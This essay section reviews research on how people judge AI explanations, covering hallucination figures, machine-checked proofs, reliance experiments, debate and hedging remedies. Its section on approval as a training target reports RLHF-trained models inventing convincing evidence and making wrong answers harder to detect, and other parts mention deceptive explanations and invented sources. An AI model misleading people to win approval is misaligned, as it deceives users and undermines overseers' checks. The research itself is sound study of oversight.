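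Users who compare companies' own figures may be badly misled. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis puts the same model's rate at 50%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis must be measuring different things. For example, one might count wrong answers as a share of all answers, and the other as a share of failures.

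The AA-Omniscience questions also test facts rather than explanations. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date might still make up a mechanism when asked how something works. Explanations leave more room for partly right answers, which makes both guessing and admissions of ignorance harder to measure.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can now accept an AI system's proof without deciding whether the system understands it. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a fairly simple program can check that every step follows from the ones before. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how clear or confident the author sounds.

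An early example was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in 2024 solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean. The three included the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. People have the same reason to accept these proofs whether they think AlphaProof is just a very large look-up table or think it understands algebra better than any contestant. Today's models are much better at mathematics, but the reason for accepting a checked proof from them is the same.

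Proofs without such a check depend on trust or on expert readers, even when people write them. In 1983 the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein announced that the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetry, was complete. The proof ran to thousands of pages, and the part on quasithin groups had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. The proof was incomplete in 1983 even though other mathematicians had excellent reasons to think that the people behind it understood the mathematics.

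A computer check, such as one in Lean, provides only part of what people want from an explainer. It shows that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The proof may also not help them understand why the theorem is true. A student who wants to understand why still needs a source that can explain it, and Lean does not test whether an explanation is clear.

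Most questions outside mathematics and software cannot be put in a form that a computer can check completely, but people can still test some explanations by measurement. Suppose a surveyor or a chatbot tells a homeowner that condensation is keeping a wall damp. Moisture condenses on a wall only when its surface is colder than the dew point, a temperature that depends on how warm and humid the air is. A cheap sensor can record the conditions in the room and on the wall for a week or two. If the wall stays wet but its surface never gets cold enough, condensation is not keeping it damp, however well the surveyor or chatbot explained it.

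## Experiments on how people rely on explanations from AI

A homeowner can use a sensor to check a chatbot's diagnosis of condensation, but many people will just read the explanation and decide whether to buy a fan. To test how well people make such decisions, researchers give them questions along with an AI system's answers, some of which the researchers know are wrong. They then count how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes, because someone who rejected every answer would never be misled but would also get no help.

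### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. These probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users seldom see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can judge answers equally well from the explanations that models write.

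In the first experiments, 122 US adults each read explanations of 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The table shows how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

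| Model that gave the answers | Using the model's own probabilities | Using participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

Participants did only slightly better than chance. On the exam questions, those who thought they knew a subject well were not reliably better at judging answers about it.

Cruz and Lombrozo's participants did better at telling complete explanations from circular ones. The participants and questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people recognise empty explanations more easily than wrong ones.

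Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. This finding is less informative because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%, so even someone who knew roughly how well these models usually did would have overestimated their accuracy. Today's models would answer many more of the questions correctly, which would reduce the overestimate but would not by itself help users find the remaining mistakes.

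In further experiments with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Both scores are lower than in the first experiments, probably in part because the researchers assigned the sure and unsure wording regardless of whether the model was right.

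Most participants then did what the model suggested. In the exam experiments, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Deferring was therefore reasonable for these participants, who mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. But they could not recognise the answers they should have looked up elsewhere.

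### When an explanation supports a wrong answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how people respond to right and wrong answers from AI. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them answers from Theta, the fictitious system that Chen and colleagues also used. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations and links came from real AI products.

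The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two. They show how often people's final answers would be right if the system were right half the time, as Theta was, or 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | People's accuracy if the system is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if the system is right 90% of the time |
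|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without an explanation or links. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers looked plausible.

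Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones, but this difference could be due to chance. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

The best design depends on how often the system is right. Links alone gave the best results at Theta's accuracy, but adding an explanation would give better results for any system that is right more than about 57% of the time. This assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, which is doubtful for easier questions. Still, a warning that explanations increase overreliance is incomplete, because people using a system that is usually right may lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

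Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the answers were right. They rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When Theta gave an explanation without links, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who said they would probably ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. We would expect this drop if Nguyen's account of clarity is right, but it is not a clean test of the account, because the explanations added information and some participants may have had nothing left to ask.

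Participants did notice some flaws. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, for example, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still accepted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of a wrong answer in this experiment, unlike in the later one by Chen and colleagues.

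Having links helped some people even though they did not click on them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked, 24% if they had links but did not click, and about 20% if they had no links. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. The linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant, but the sources chatbots supply are not always so, and some chatbots have invented sources. If people trust an answer more just because it has links, fake links could do a lot of harm.

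### Explanations written to deceive

Theta's mistakes were unintentional, but Valdemar Danry and colleagues studied deliberate deception. They asked people to judge news headlines with help from a language model, which sometimes gave an honest explanation of why a headline was true or false, and sometimes a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong verdict with no explanation. People were less easily persuaded when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its reasons would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. So participants could detect an invalid argument, but that gave them little protection against a valid argument from false premises, like that of the surveyor who wrongly blames groundwater.

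A false explanation can also leave people with mistaken ideas that they use later. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people identified architectural styles with an AI system's help. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task, both with the system and when they later worked alone. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) notes that a false explanation can have this lasting effect even if it comes with correct advice. For example, a homeowner who rightly fits a fan to dry out a wall, but for a reason the chatbot made up, may misdiagnose the next damp wall.

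### What happens when approval is the target

A system can learn to be misleadingly persuasive without anyone intending it. Developers usually train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking people about every answer would be too slow and expensive. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

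Anything that makes people approve of an answer can therefore become more common, whether or not it improves the answer. This includes many of the signs people use to judge who understands, such as length, confidence, consistency and plausible detail. If judges cannot check whether an answer is correct, the reward model learns from whatever they used instead.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a chatbot is right half the time, and that judges approve 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, or 55% overall. Training could raise overall approval to 65% by making the chatbot right 70% of the time, which would increase the share of approved answers that are right from 73% to 86%. But training could also raise approval to 65% by making the wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 50% of them, and that share would then fall to 62%.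 Someone who watched only the approval rate could not tell which had happened, and the training will tend towards whichever is easier.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the bad outcome in small models that are now out of date. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. In a second task, the model wrote short programs and got a reward if they passed two easy tests. The team chose this reward because people who checked the programs mostly relied on a few simple tests.

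People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question about a story and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
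| Stories, public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but their mistakes were harder to see. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, but afterwards its arguments were more consistent. Models invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence they invented afterwards was more convincing. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

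Major bugs in the team's code may have caused much of this effect, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post on ICLR Blogposts by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They report that the training process cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the stories at all, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. When they gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model being trained, and used a newer language model, training on the votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

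The original paper's first author replied that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help. The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the experiment with human judges. They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has happened in products that companies optimised for users' feedback.

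The judges in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers, so it remains good evidence that training can make mistakes more convincing, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The rerun suggests that the risk depends largely on whether a model can win approval by being right. A model that has the whole story can, but one that lacks the facts and is judged by people who cannot check them can win approval mainly by sounding good. That is a bad sign for questions like the homeowner's, because a chatbot has not seen the wall and the user cannot tell whether its diagnosis is right.

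Public votes raise the same concern, even when nobody trains on them. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend only about a minute on a comparison. In 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena estimated how much the votes depended on style, such as the length of an answer and its use of headings, lists and bold type. Length mattered most, and several models changed rank after the team adjusted for style. The votes still have some value, because a longer answer can contain more useful information and the strongest models still did well after the adjustment.

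Training on votes can turn a mild preference into a much stronger tendency. Wen and colleagues cite research by Singhal and colleagues, who used a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The resulting language model wrote long answers of lower quality. Longer answers from people may often have been better, but a language model can easily add words.

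### Feeling informed and being informed

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation helped them understand an AI system, and whether they trust the system. Truss and colleagues asked both questions in an experiment with 128 people. Each participant saw seven charts showing what had influenced an AI system's predictions about matters such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. They saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

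On a scale from 1 to 5, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who felt they understood more also tended to trust more. In a statistical analysis, the change in perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust.

The researchers did not test anyone's understanding, so the results do not show that people trusted the systems more because they understood them better. The ratings measured people's sense of their own understanding, not whether they thought the AI understood. A favourable impression of the written explanation could also have raised the ratings of both trust and understanding. Some of the explanations gave people other reasons for trust. In the one about circuit boards, people read that similar charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%,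 which could have made them trust the prediction more without understanding the chart any better.

Baer and colleagues tested what people could do after reading an explanation. They showed 200 participants wavy lines, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. One short stretch of each line contained a peak if the line belonged to the first class and a dip if it belonged to the second. Other peaks and dips had no bearing on the class, so people needed to know where to look. The explanation was a coloured band marking the stretch that the AI had used.

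For some participants, the band was in exactly the right place. For others, the researchers shifted it so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines, finding out the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

| How much of the right stretch the band covered | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
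|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

The two groups that saw the least accurate explanations scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned almost nothing. Yet 40% of participants in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct explanations. Participants' sense of understanding was related to their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly. It was therefore least informative when the explanations were faulty and people most needed a warning.

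Even among the 51 people given a correct explanation, with perfectly placed bands, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and only 12 of these 23 could say what rule it followed. The other 11 may have learned to use the band without working out the rule, or may have found the rule hard to put into words. Like the skilled technician who cannot explain a repair, they had one ability we expect from someone who understands but lacked another.

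The task was artificial, and people usually know more about damp walls than about meaningless wavy lines. That knowledge might help them notice a bad explanation, or it might make one seem more familiar and convincing.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of AI systems other than chatbots, and found an average correlation of about .19 between explainability and trust. Explainability would then account for less than 4% of the variation in trust, a weaker link than we should see if understanding a system's reasons reliably led people to trust it. Results varied between studies by much more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

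A higher correlation would not necessarily be better. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, in work that Atf and Lewis cite, argue that people who can see how a system works may rightly decide not to trust it. If explanations raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones, the average effect could be close to zero even though the explanations were helping users decide which systems to trust. Atf and Lewis measured how much people trusted the systems, so we cannot tell from their figures whether this happened.

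### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for a system to sound unsure when it is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues found that people rated answers that began "I am not sure" as less likely to be correct than those that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To estimate the benefit, the researchers reanalysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own probabilities. In these cases, people made more realistic estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

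Their own answers were no more accurate, because they could not work out the right answer just from knowing that the model was unsure. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found much the same in 2020 when they showed people a numerical confidence score for each of an AI system's predictions. A warning that the model is unsure is more useful to someone who can ask another source or postpone the decision, and a homeowner can usually do both.

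Hedging can do harm when the system's answer is right. In one example, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers instructed it to sound unsure, it invented a reason for doubt, writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Kim and colleagues report that some ways of wording uncertainty have reduced overreliance in experiments and others have not.

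**An opposing explanation.** Readers who see only the case for an answer have to think of objections on their own. Chenglei Si and colleagues had people check factual claims using a language model, and people relied too much on its wrong explanations. When the model instead argued both that a claim was true and that it was false, people were misled less often but lost some of the benefit of correct explanations. Overall, they did no better than people who used a search engine. Kim and colleagues note that this experiment was small, with 16 people in each group.

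Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from debates, in which two AI models defended opposite answers to a question about a story. The people judging could not read the whole story, but they could see which quotations from it were genuine. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Some of this improvement must come from having any information about the story. The quotations also gave judges something to check, and people might not have that when two chatbots argue about the cause of a damp patch. Debates also take longer to read than a single answer, so they make most sense when a mistake would be serious.

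People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's have something to compare it with. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting a system's advice, such as having them wait for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose designs by user preference would probably drop the most effective ones.

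People may give their own view too little weight even when they answer first. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment on country populations, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. When the two differed, they usually switched to the AI's, and they became no more accurate. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes another experiment, in which people made numerical estimates and then received advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight than their own first estimate, and still more if it came with an explanation. They gave it less weight when the explanation gave them reason to think the advice might be poor. Neither experiment included a group that didn't answer first, so answering first may still have reduced people's reliance on the AI. Answering first can also do harm if someone with little knowledge becomes attached to a wrong answer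 and rejects a right one.

Goldman thought that past success might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, and AI systems can build a track record by answering thousands of test questions. A good record can justify relying on a system even when its explanations are hard to judge, but it gives only the system's average accuracy. If a system is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a user who always accepts its answers will be right 80% of the time. A user who rejects one answer in five to allow for its mistakes, but cannot tell which answers are wrong, will be right only 68% of the time, because most of the rejected answers will have been correct.

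People may also overreact to the mistakes in a record. In-Mind cites research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make errors. If they rely on their own judgement instead, and it is less accurate than the algorithm, they will make more errors. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on methods for encouraging appropriate reliance, including telling people how accurate a system is. The record also has to come from questions similar to the one being asked. A chatbot that has done well on thousands of physics exam questions may explain condensation correctly, but nobody has tested it on this homeowner's wall.
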